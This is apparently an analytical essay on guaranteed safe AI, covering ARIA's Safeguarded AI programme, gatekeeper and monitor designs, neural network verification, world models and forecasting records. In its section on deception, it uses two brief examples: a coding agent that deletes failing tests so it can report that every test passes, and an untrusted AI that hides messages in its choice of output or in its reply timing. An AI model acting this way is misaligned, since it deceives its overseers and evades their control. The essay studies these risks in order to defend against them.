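To evaluate this, the verifier compares a run of the world model in which the AI acts with one in which it does nothing. Both runs have the same weather, demand and equipment failures, so the AI is not responsible for a blackout that would have happened anyway. But an AI that never does anything also meets this specification, much as a program that always returns an empty list meets a careless specification of sorting. A useful system needs a second specification for how well it does its job, and Dalrymple's plan included one.

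The verifier then has to prove that the AI meets the specification in the world model. In Dalrymple's version, the proof covers every starting condition in a defined set. AI searches for the proof, and a proof checker confirms the result. If the proof fails because the AI would cause a blackout in some situation, developers can add that situation to the AI's training and try again.

After the AI goes into use, a monitor compares incoming measurements with the world model. If they don't match, a simpler backup controller takes over. In one version of this arrangement, the verifier checks before each action only that the backup controller could still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If this check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over immediately. This makes the proof much easier because the verifier never has to predict what the advanced AI will do over the next month.

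Dalrymple and colleagues gave a formula for how errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this minimum is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. Short periods of use with regular checks are therefore much easier to guarantee.

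### Levels of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues ranked verifiers from 0 to 10:

| Level | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised to standardized to partly random | Evidence about the cases tested |
| 4–5 | Fuzzing, which at level 5 also uses the system's internal states | More failures found, but no bound on those that remain |
| 6–7 | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever | An estimate that improves with computing time |
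| 8 | The same, with a known limit on what is still uncovered | A bound after a finite time |
| 9 | Proof | An upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | A proof short enough for people to read | The same bound, which people can check themselves |

They considered levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees. At level 9, people rely on a proof checker instead of reading the proof.

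World models have their own scale, from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a machine-learned simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4 somebody has proved that it agrees with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. Level 3 covers limited properties that people can write down fairly easily, while level 7 would cover everything people might want in every situation.

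A system can rank high on one scale and low on another. Claude's proofs that library code never crashes would reach level 9 for the verifier but only about level 3 for the specification, and better proof search would not raise the specification level.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an early 2025 defense by Nora Ammann, one of the 17 researchers, describes the limits of the approach. She did not think it promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It was meant to contain a highly advanced AI, rather than give it the right goals, while people used the AI for tasks that scientists understand well, such as managing electricity grids and supply chains. She also argued that a guarantee need not promise absolute safety, since a proof that the risk is at most 1% is still a guarantee.

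### ARIA changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds, has put £59 million into testing these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI program began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

Dalrymple, its first director, called his version of the design a "gatekeeper". He forecast a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as electricity grids, supply chains or clinical trials, by the end of the program. The AI would have to outperform existing methods and cope better with disruptions, and its full use in that field would have to be worth billions of pounds.

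He also hoped for an international agreement to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. He modeled this as a game between competing developers and found that cooperation could become a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice, under two main conditions. The approach would have to be able to protect humanity from rogue AI in less than 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. This forecast is much clearer than "soon", though it depends on the simplifications in his model.

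In 2025, ARIA invited proposals for a single £18 million grant to develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed. Proposals were due by October 1, and less than two months later ARIA stopped the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the necessary abilities would soon appear without a dedicated team, and that ARIA would probably not have chosen any of the applicants.

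ARIA decided to expand its tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that water systems, power grids and air traffic control rely on.

ARIA then canceled its next round of funding for AI in physical systems. According to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. The original demonstrations were supposed to show a safer way to offer AI than a general chatbot, but a safer way does less to reduce the danger if people can get unsafe AI elsewhere. Dalrymple became a technical advisor, and Ammann replaced him as director.

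In *Safeguarded AI*, the new plan of May 2026, Ammann confirmed that the £18 million had gone to tools. She judged that a timely international consensus on the gatekeeper had become less likely and turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Energy, transport and medical devices remain planned for later. To succeed, the program now has to demonstrate AI-assisted verification on important systems and build the tools that make it possible, but it no longer has to show an AI controller outperforming existing methods.

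By the fall of 2026, ARIA was seeking teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams would work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team would attack each finished system. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists October 31 as the deadline for the latest proposals and November 30 as the notification date. That leaves these teams about a year before the program ends.

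ARIA presents these changes as a response to faster AI progress. For proof search, the results of 2026 support this explanation, since general-purpose models such as Claude produced very large proofs without the research ARIA had planned. Spending £18 million to develop the same ability would probably have been a waste.

But the canceled research was also meant to help scientists build world models and to train neural networks that are easy to verify. Dalrymple expected AI companies to soon supply many of the necessary abilities, and proofs about ordinary software don't test that forecast for world models or easily verified networks.

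The changes also narrowed the original aim. A firewall is ordinary software, and DARPA's HACMS program had already shown that verified software could withstand skilled attackers. Proving that an AI can safely run part of an electricity grid would have been new. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists active research on certifying AI agents, and the existing projects on physical systems could run to their planned end. But the successful demonstration forecast in 2024 is no longer the program's goal. ARIA withdrew the forecast two years before it was due, so it was never fully tested.

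Both explanations can be true. AI made one part of the plan unnecessary, and its rapid spread made another part less useful. ARIA published its reasons for each change, which makes its forecast easier to assess than one that its authors stop mentioning.

### Four kinds of target

These forecasts cover four kinds of target. Ordinary software is the easiest, because its specification can often refer only to what happens inside a computer. Infrastructure includes physical machines such as locks, drones and DNA synthesizers. A proof about an AI's output covers one plan or program, so nobody has to trust or understand the AI that produced it. A proof about the AI system itself has to cover everything the system might do in the situations the specification includes.

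| Target | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Verification becomes mainstream (Kleppmann) | Foreseeable future | Proofs much cheaper; "mainstream" undefined |
| Ordinary software | A verified industrial control program in an afternoon (Goldhaber and Omohundro) | Mid-2026 | Similar speed for a small program; weeks for Signal |
| Infrastructure | DNA machines and drones run only with a proof of safety (Tegmark and Omohundro) | "Soon" | Too vague to score |
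| Infrastructure | AI-assisted proofs about important systems, starting with cybersecurity (Ammann) | Late 2027 | ARIA is selecting teams |
| AI outputs | An expert-level AI prover, needed to check AI plans against a world model (Dalrymple and colleagues) | "Coming years" | Largely achieved; the world models are a separate task |
| AI systems | An AI controller with a guarantee outperforms existing methods in one field (Dalrymple) | Late 2027 | No longer the program's goal |
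| AI systems | AGI consists of code with proofs (Tegmark and Omohundro) | "Soon", and before AGI | Too vague to score |

Success with software is only weak evidence about the other targets, which can be very different. For example, Goldhaber and Omohundro's suggested projects included a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of such claims, called this a compact test of the whole approach and bet Goldhaber $10,000 against $1,000 that it would not happen.

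Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has both verified such a design and made at least three of the locks. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. At these odds, Goldhaber needed about a 9% chance of winning to break even. He later put his chances below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. The lack of projects doesn't show that such a lock is impossible.

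### Will AI help in time?

Most of these plans rely on AI to do work that would take people too long. The guarantees therefore have to come after AI can help build them but before waiting for them becomes too dangerous. Critics and defenders of guaranteed safe AI disagree about whether that leaves enough time.

Andrew Dickson, whose 2024 critique Ammann quotes in her reply, accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but argued that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modeling the world and writing specifications. If overcoming them required a superintelligent AI, help would come "too late", because the danger would already have arrived.

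Ammann agreed that people would have to produce formal models much faster than in the past. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argued that AI could help with this well before it became superintelligent, much as it already helped programmers. An assistant could suggest parts of a model, propose corrections, look for surprising cases that reveal a mistake, and extract hypotheses from scientific papers. As early evidence, she cited a research system called WorldCoder and rapid progress in theorem proving, where success rates on one standard set of problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

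Both sides expected AI to get better at proofs, so neither the theorem-proving results nor the much larger proofs of 2026 settle the dispute. The two sides disagree about modeling, and the evidence on that since early 2025 is mixed.

AI has done well at modeling machines that already have precise documentation. Claude's interpreter is a formal model of a processor's basic instructions. Zellic used AI to verify a program on the far more complicated x86 processors within weeks of starting. These results support Ammann, since neither project needed a superintelligent AI.

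A processor's manual gives the exact effect of each instruction, but no such manual exists for a supply chain. According to ARIA, one of its teams interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry while developing mathematical models of how companies make and deliver drugs. An AI assistant can help write such a model faster, but somebody still has to find out what these people know. This supports Dickson's claim that the early stages are the hard part, though not his suggestion that only superintelligence could help.

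Some of the danger is already here, and ARIA (2026) cited attacks and software flaws involving AI when it explained its turn to cybersecurity. Protecting software now depends on whether defenders can verify important programs faster than attackers can find flaws in them. It is less clear how soon guarantees will be needed for AI that controls physical systems, but ARIA has moved its next demonstrations away from that problem.

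Faster modeling carries a risk that faster proof search does not, because a proof checker can't detect a false description of the world. Ammann therefore wanted people to audit the world models and opposed fully automating the work. Her 2026 plan lists as an open question whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they don't, people would have to check AI-written world models much more carefully, which would use up some of the time that AI had saved.

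## Can a proof cover a neural network or the physical world?

A neural network is a program, so people can in principle prove things about it. It turns numbers into other numbers by multiplying, adding and applying simple functions, and its behavior depends on its parameters, which are values adjusted during training. Researchers have built tools that automatically prove some properties of small networks, but these are much simpler than what people usually mean by "safe".

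### What neural network verifiers prove

The most common property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't alter the output. For an image x and a limit r on how much each pixel may change, the property is:

for every image y, if each pixel of y is within r of the same pixel of x, then the network gives x and y the same label

Suppose a network correctly labels a photo of a stop sign. A proof of local robustness shows that the label can't change if each pixel changes by at most a small amount, r, as when the photo is slightly faded or speckled. The proof doesn't cover a photo of the same sign from another angle, because that changes many pixels by more than r. It also doesn't show that the label is right, since a network that calls every image a stop sign is perfectly robust.

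A verifier can't try every altered image, so it works with ranges. If a pixel can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and the network doubles it, the result lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The verifier calculates such ranges through the whole network, ending with a range for each label's score. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network will label every image within the pixel ranges a stop sign.

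The ranges often come out too wide because the verifier doesn't record all the ways the numbers depend on each other. In the discussion below *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro gave the example of x − x, which is always 0. If x is between 0 and 1, simple range arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. Cutting the range of x in half and checking each half separately narrows this to between −½ and ½. But halving the range of every pixel in a 28-by-28 image gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cases, a number with 237 digits. Modern verifiers therefore record some of the relationships and choose carefully which ranges to cut.

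Researchers compare these tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. The latest round was announced for July 2026 (VNN-COMP, *7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, 2026). In the previous round, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). For each problem, a tool had a limited time to prove a property or find a counterexample, such as an altered image that gets a different label. It earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

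The organizers could check a counterexample by running it through the network, but the tools did not have to supply proofs that others could check. Generally, they could catch a false claim of proof only when somebody produced a counterexample. The results therefore depend on the verifiers having no serious bugs, whereas a small proof checker can confirm a proof in Lean.

The networks vary greatly in size. In ACAS Xu, a benchmark from research on collision avoidance for drones, each network has about 13,000 parameters. Another benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has roughly 3,000 times as many as VGG-16. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, because a verifier may succeed on a large network if only a few pixels can change and fail on a smaller one if they all can. Kaulen and colleagues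 write that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

### Why large models are harder

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argued that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He also warned against treating computer arithmetic as exact. Computers round their results, so the order of the steps can change the answer. In a standard number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A large language model does billions of additions for each word, and their order can vary from run to run.

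Omohundro replied that number formats have exact definitions, so a verifier can widen its ranges to cover the rounding. Another participant in the discussion objected that for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, the ranges would become so wide that they ruled nothing out. Omohundro accepted that trying to bound the behavior of such models might not be fruitful.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a 2025 post by a supporter of formal methods, calls proofs about the learned network itself a "nonstarter". Its main evidence is a 2024 project in which Gross and colleagues proved facts about how well tiny networks perform a toy task. The computation needed for the proofs grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width, so a network ten times as wide would need nearly a thousand times as much.

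Better AI provers may help less with neural networks than they have with software. Programmers build software from loops and subroutines that they can explain, and a proof can follow this structure. With induction, a few steps can cover a loop that runs a billion times. Training doesn't have to produce such structure, so there may be no short proof for an AI to find.

### Why "does not deceive" has no formal statement

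Local robustness refers only to pixels and labels, which are numbers inside the computer. Deceiving people means trying to make them believe something false. Stating "this system does not deceive" as precisely would require defining which numbers in a network amount to a belief or an intention, what every possible sentence means, and what a listener would conclude from it. Researchers have not agreed on how to define any of these.

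Simpler substitutes don't capture the idea. A rule that the system never says anything false forbids honest mistakes but allows misleading truths. For example, a coding agent could delete the tests its program fails and then truthfully report that the program passes every test in the project. Dickson pointed out that genuine photographs shown out of context can mislead people in the same way.

Ammann proposed limiting what an untrusted AI can communicate, which doesn't require a definition of deception. Suppose 1,024 schedules for a power grid all meet the specification. The AI could send a hidden 10-bit message by choosing one of them, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests also proving that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit.

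This requires a specification that allows exactly one output, but many useful tasks have several good answers. A commenter on her post added that an AI could still send information by varying how long it took to reply. The method also can't make a chatbot honest, because a chatbot is useful only if it can say many different things.

### Proofs about what the AI produces

Tegmark and Omohundro expected the final verified system to be ordinary code, generally not a neural network. Ammann largely agreed with Hatfield-Dodds that large models are intractable to verify, but replied that guaranteed safe AI does not depend on proofs about them, because a "gatekeeper" would check a proof about each plan or program that a network produced.

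Hatfield-Dodds doubted that ordinary code would match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people would still have to deal with the risks of using neural networks for them. Another critic expected the gatekeeper to be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if people required it for every potentially dangerous use.

How serious this is depends on the task. AI can now write verified code for some jobs, so the gatekeeper has become more practical wherever ordinary code is good enough, as it often is for controlling a pump. But nobody knows how to write ordinary code that recognizes pedestrians as well as a neural network does. If a car relies on such a network, verifying only the code around the network doesn't avoid the problem.

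### Models of the physical world

A gatekeeper that approves physical actions also needs a model of their effects. In a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said the aim was to make harm "impossible according to the laws of physics", which even a superintelligent AI can't break. Proving this about a machine would require an accurate description of both the machine and the laws.

Dickson objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols, much as Fetzer had argued in 1988 about programs. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software, but they did not prove anything about the physical process of landing. According to an analysis Dickson cited, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

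He also asked how anyone would know that the machine they were using was the one described in the proof, since the manufacturer could have added a defect or a backdoor. Ammann suggested using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but agreed that people would also need to trust the hardware.

In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds said that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time examining specific threats directly.

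Ammann replied that the model only has to allow for everything that could really happen, which makes it a sound overapproximation. A model can correctly state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting what it will be. It can also allow for a range of starting conditions, so it doesn't need complete measurements of them.

Suppose a controller holds the temperature of a chemical tank to at most 48 degrees before any outside disturbance, such as a hot day. The engineers assume that a disturbance adds at most 1 degree. The proof is then one line:

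temperature ≤ 48 + 1 = 49 ≤ 50

So the proof shows that the tank never exceeds its limit of 50 degrees. But if a real disturbance adds 3 degrees, the temperature reaches 51. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about disturbances was false.

The engineers could instead assume that disturbances add up to 3 degrees. The proof would then fail, and they would have to redesign the controller to hold the tank to 47 degrees, which might slow production. A model that allows disturbances of any size is sound, but the engineers couldn't use it to prove any limit.

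Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that a model could be sound and still tight enough to prove something useful. This objection is too strong for a chemical tank, which engineers can measure for years and design with a wide safety margin, but it is more plausible for a system whose important disturbances nobody has listed.

Ammann's example of a simple model that works was the simulation in which Google DeepMind's table tennis robot did all its learning. The hardest part to model was the ball hitting the soft rubber of the bat, which the researchers approximated with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann noted that nobody had proved a limit on the model's error, so the robot is evidence that rough models can be useful, not that they are sound.

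Attackers make the problem worse because they look for whatever the model leaves out. In a digital model of a memory chip, reading one row never changes another, but in many real chips, reading a row repeatedly can flip bits in neighboring rows. Attackers can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to discover secret keys. Omohundro gave this example himself in *Provably Safe AI* and concluded that a full solution would probably need a model that includes the chip's materials and electromagnetism.

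### How much of the risk a proof removes

A proof about a model can still support a statement about the real world, if people can estimate how likely the model is to be wrong. Let ε be the proved limit on the risk of harm as long as reality stays within the model, and let δ be the chance that it doesn't. (In the formula for repeated steps by Dalrymple and colleagues, ε stood for the chance of a model error, which is δ here.) The total risk has two parts:

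P(harm) = P(harm | model holds) × P(model holds) + P(harm | model fails) × P(model fails)

The first part is at most ε, because the proof limits the risk to ε when the model holds. The second part is at most δ, because even if harm is certain when the model fails, the model fails with probability δ. So:

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is 2%, the total risk is at most 2.0001%. A better proof that reduced ε to zero would lower this bound only to 2%, while a better model that reduced δ to 1% would almost halve it.

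The first proof may still have been worth having. If the risk within the model had been 10% without it, the total risk could have been almost 12%.

Estimating δ takes real-world evidence. If about 150 independent trials under realistic conditions all stay within the model, people can be 95% confident that δ is below 2%. To show that δ is below one in a million, they would need about three million such trials. Even then, the estimate wouldn't apply to an attacker who creates conditions the trials never included.

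### Monitoring

Ammann relies on the monitor and the backup controller to reduce the harm when a model fails. If they prevent harm in nine out of ten such cases, the limit on total risk falls from ε + δ to ε + δ/10, or about 0.2% in the example.

Whether the backup works depends on how fast things go wrong. Suppose the tank's alarm goes off when the temperature passes 49 degrees, the highest value the model allows, and emergency cooling takes 30 seconds to stop a rise. If the disturbance adds 1 degree per minute, the temperature peaks at 49.5, below the tank's limit of 50. If it adds all 3 degrees within ten seconds, the temperature passes 50 before the cooling takes effect. Monitoring is even less useful for irreversible actions, such as releasing a virus.

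Commenting on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be "entirely pointless" if people really had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", which can sound unconditional, but not a good objection to the design, because Ammann never claimed that δ was zero.

### DNA synthesis

The two sides disagree most concretely about machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want a proof that each DNA sequence is safe for humans, and said this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson thought that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body for years. The most advanced simulation he cited, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

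Ammann answered that a much narrower check could show that a virus can't infect people. A computer would compare each protein encoded in the virus's DNA with each protein on the surface of human cells, modeling only a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If no pair could help the virus get in, the virus could not infect anyone. She acknowledged that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and that her wider plan to protect against dangerous DNA was too hard for current technology. The test would miss DNA that causes harm without infecting anyone, such as by encoding a toxin.

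Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had never proposed automating the decision about which DNA is safe. They had assumed that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and that the machine would make only those.

| What the machine checks | What people must know first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The DNA can't harm anyone | How any sequence could affect the human body | Far beyond current biology |
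| No protein it encodes helps a virus enter human cells | How the proteins interact | Rejects some gene therapies and misses toxins |
| The sequence is on an approved list | Which sequences are safe enough to approve | Blocks all new sequences until the board approves them |

Engineers could realistically verify the list check, because ordinary software can compare two sequences. They would also have to prevent tampering with the machine. But the board would make all the judgments about biology, so the proof would not be evidence that the approved sequences were harmless. The board would also have to consider whether someone could join several approved sequences into something dangerous.

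### Safety specifications

In *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds suggested the harder exercise of writing a safety specification for a biology laboratory. The specification would have to block dangerous outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on preventing engineered pandemics. The same experiment can help one person develop a vaccine and another a weapon. Hatfield-Dodds argued that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology.

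Ammann proposed that engineers define, for each application, which states the system must avoid and, separately, what it should achieve, rather than specify everything people value. For the chemical tank, they could require that the temperature never exceed 50 degrees and that each batch finish on time. This works for the temperature, but the tank can meet both requirements while holding the wrong chemical.

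Even experts in a narrow field can choose the wrong formal definition. One participant in the same discussion, who had worked on security proofs in cryptography, said that mistakes in the proofs or in the definition of "security" were still common after decades of research. For example, researchers had proved several security properties of the procedure that devices use to agree on keys for Wi-Fi, but in 2017 others found an attack, called KRACK, that tricked devices into reusing a key. The attack did not contradict the proof, because the formal model had not specified when a device should install a key.

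A proof checker can find a mistake in a proof, but it would not have found that omission. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* therefore recommends proof as one of several imperfect layers of defense. Omohundro would rather close the gap between specifications and the world than rely fully on multiple layers.

### The bet on an unpickable lock

Hatfield-Dodds also called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied in early 2025 that this was unfair because the main paper was less than a year old. That defense is weaker now that ARIA no longer aims to demonstrate an AI controller with a guarantee.

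His bet with Goldhaber is about a much smaller demonstration, the provably unpickable lock. Besides the deadlines for making the locks and for picking one, they agreed on these terms in *Provably Safe AI*:

- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys.
- People trying to pick the lock can study the design beforehand.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt to pick it, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, neither side wins and each gives half of its stake to charity.
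- The team that runs the online forum LessWrong settles disputes.

A common type of lock shows why a proof about a physical device needs an accurate model of it. A lock with five pins, each with ten possible heights, has 100,000 possible keys. If the pins were perfectly aligned, a picker would have to get all five right at once. In a real lock the pins are slightly out of line, so they catch one at a time and the picker can set each one separately, with at most 50 positions to try. A proof that assumes perfectly aligned pins would not apply to any lock a factory could make.

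The bettors did not agree on a formal definition of "pick". One participant asked whether a custom-built device would count, and suggested excluding a robot arm that takes the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another answered that defining "pick" is a large part of the verification, so whoever writes the proof should define it and an arbiter should decide whether the definition is adequate.

Someone else asked about an electronic device shaped like a key that could sense a lock's pins and adjust itself to fit. Omohundro replied that a security proof always applies to a specified class of attackers. He wanted locks that could resist even this device, and suggested physically separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker could learn nothing about the correct key from the part within reach.

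The bet is still open. Goldhaber lowered his estimate of his chances to below 10% but didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone could speed up such a project. He loses his $1,000 unless somebody produces the verified design and the three locks by the end of December.

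## How much should the record count against the current forecasts?

One way to judge a forecast is to ignore its details and count how often similar forecasts came true. For example, a city could estimate the chance that a new tram line will open on time by checking how often earlier lines did. The past cases used for such an estimate are called the reference class.

This method works best when there are many past cases and they closely resemble the new one. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained that people use the method's good reputation to support much looser arguments. He suggested calling a comparison with a few vaguely similar cases an analogy. By that standard, the history of automatic programming is closer to an analogy. Few of its forecasts had a date, many of the forecasters knew each other, and they were writing about programs that people could read, not neural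 networks.

The method's main weakness is that its answer depends on which reference class a forecast is put in. A forecast that an AI will run a power grid with a proved limit on the risk can be classed as a promise of machine-made guarantees, and most such promises failed. It can also be classed as a plan to prove something about a computer system, which people have done repeatedly since 2009. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that defining probability differently does not avoid this problem, since it also affects people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

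### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who died in 1827, gave a rule for turning such a count into a probability in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902). If something has succeeded s times in n attempts, the chance that it succeeds next time is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first attempt, every value of that chance was equally likely.

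Suppose each decade from 1966 to 2026 counts as one attempt to build a machine that turns what people want into proved programs, in any field. All six attempts failed, so the chance for the next decade is (0 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 1 in 8. Other definitions of success give other answers:

| What counts as success | Successful decades out of six | Chance for the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| A machine turns people's wishes into proved programs in any field | 0 | 1/8, or 12.5% |
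| A machine writes ordinary programs in nearly any field, without a proof | 1, because of language models | 2/8, or 25% |
| Somebody proves a useful program correct | 2, because of CompCert and seL4, then the AI proofs of 2026 | 3/8, or 37.5% |

A narrower class can give a stranger result, in which the hardest target gets the best odds because it has the shortest history. If only attempts to build an AI controller with a guarantee count, and the first full decade of trying is not over yet, n is 0 and the rule gives 1 in 2.

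Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, considered these even starting odds the rule's main problem. His later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, adds that the rule's answer depends on the unit of time. In 1966, someone counting in decades would have put the chance of success by 1976 at 50%, while someone counting in years would have put it at 10 in 11, or about 91%. The second forecast is more optimistic than Herbert Simon's was.

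Davidson's remedy is to choose the starting odds from comparable cases or common sense. If the chance for the first decade was 1 in 10, six failed decades reduce the chance for the seventh to 1 in 16.

The assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success also fits badly. Technology improves, as a commenter on Davidson's post pointed out, so a decade with language models differs from one without them. Laplace himself wrote that if people change the coin at each throw, "the past can shed no light upon the future". Researchers made such a change when they replaced hand-built theorem provers with language models, but it was only partial, because somebody still has to decide what to prove.

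In his most famous example, Laplace took history to be 5,000 years long and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. He then warned that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands why it rises. Similarly, anyone who knows why the old forecasts failed can check which causes remain, which is a better guide than the number of failures.

### Which obstacles remain

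AI has removed or reduced the old obstacles for ordinary software, but it has done much less for AI that acts in the physical world:

| Obstacle | Ordinary software | AI that acts in the physical world |
|---|---|---|
| Proof search | Removed for many programs: AI agents proved Signal's core protections in four weeks | Unchanged for large neural networks: verifiers work only on much smaller ones |
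| Specification | Reduced: tools can derive one from existing tests or an older program | Unchanged: researchers have no agreed formal definition of harm or deception |
| Domain knowledge | Reduced: language models know a good deal about accounting and geology | Reduced: AI can help write models, but one team still interviewed more than 80 people about drug supply |
| Changing requirements | Reduced: AI can probably redo proofs that took people months to update | Unchanged: customers and attackers change their behavior once a system is in use |
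| Trusted base | Reduced: proofs about machine code don't rely on the compiler | Unchanged: the proof relies on a model of the surroundings |
| Adoption | Reduced: proofs cost less, though most software still has none | Unchanged: ARIA thinks an international agreement on its gatekeeper has become less likely |

The entry about changing software requirements is the least certain. It assumes that AI can update an old proof about as easily as it can write a new one, and there is little published evidence of this for large systems over several years.

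A gatekeeper would avoid the difficulty with large networks, but it would still need a specification and a model of the surroundings.

Proof search will probably keep getting easier. In his 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple noted that AI companies are eager for new tasks to train their models on. Proofs make good training tasks because a proof checker, which requires the argument to cover every case, is much harder for a model to cheat than a test.

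AI is already good at tasks for which an exact description exists. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit without help, a job estimated to take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The original toolkit served as the description of what the new one had to do.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple multiplication shows why removing one obstacle may not be enough. Suppose a guarantee for an AI in the physical world requires success at four things, with these chances:

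- finding the proof: 0.1
- writing the right specification: 0.5
- building an adequate world model: 0.3
- getting people to use the result: 0.5

These numbers are invented and only illustrate the method. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0075

That is less than 1%. If AI raises the chance of finding the proof to 0.9, the result is:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0675

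The overall chance is nine times as high, but still only about 0.067. Even a perfect prover would raise it only to 0.075. Ordinary software needs much less of a world model, so the world-model factor might be close to 1, and the same calculation would then give about 0.225.

In reality, the four steps are not independent. An AI that can find very difficult proofs can probably also help with specifications and models, and companies are more likely to adopt a method that works well. Laplace's rule for connected events is to multiply the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. If success at proofs raises the other chances to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, which are also invented, the result is:

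0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.15

That is more than twice the answer for independent steps.

Sceptics can also misuse this kind of calculation. Laplace imagined a story that passes through twenty witnesses, each of whom reports it correctly nine times out of ten. The chance that it arrives intact is below 1 in 8. By dividing a plan into twenty steps and treating them as independent, a critic can make almost any plan look hopeless, including plans that people carry out every day.

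### How accurate past forecasts of AI were

Real numbers for a calculation like this would have to come from somebody's judgment, and judgments about the future of AI have a mixed record. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions from 1950 onward, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

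The predictions disagreed widely, often by fifty years. The most common ones put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25. The British mathematician I. J. Good twice made predictions in that range. According to Muehlhauser, Good guessed in 1962 that machines would bring about an explosion in science by 1978, 16 years later. In 1970 he predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" for about 1994, 24 years later.

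Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory did not hold up, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a misread spreadsheet, and both researchers agreed with her. The column they had used recorded how each forecaster argued, not whether the forecaster was an expert, so some people, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups.

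Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. He found that 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI put AGI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of predictions by other AI researchers. The groups were very small, but this suggests that people who choose to work on a goal expect it sooner than others do. The same may be true of people who work on provable safety.

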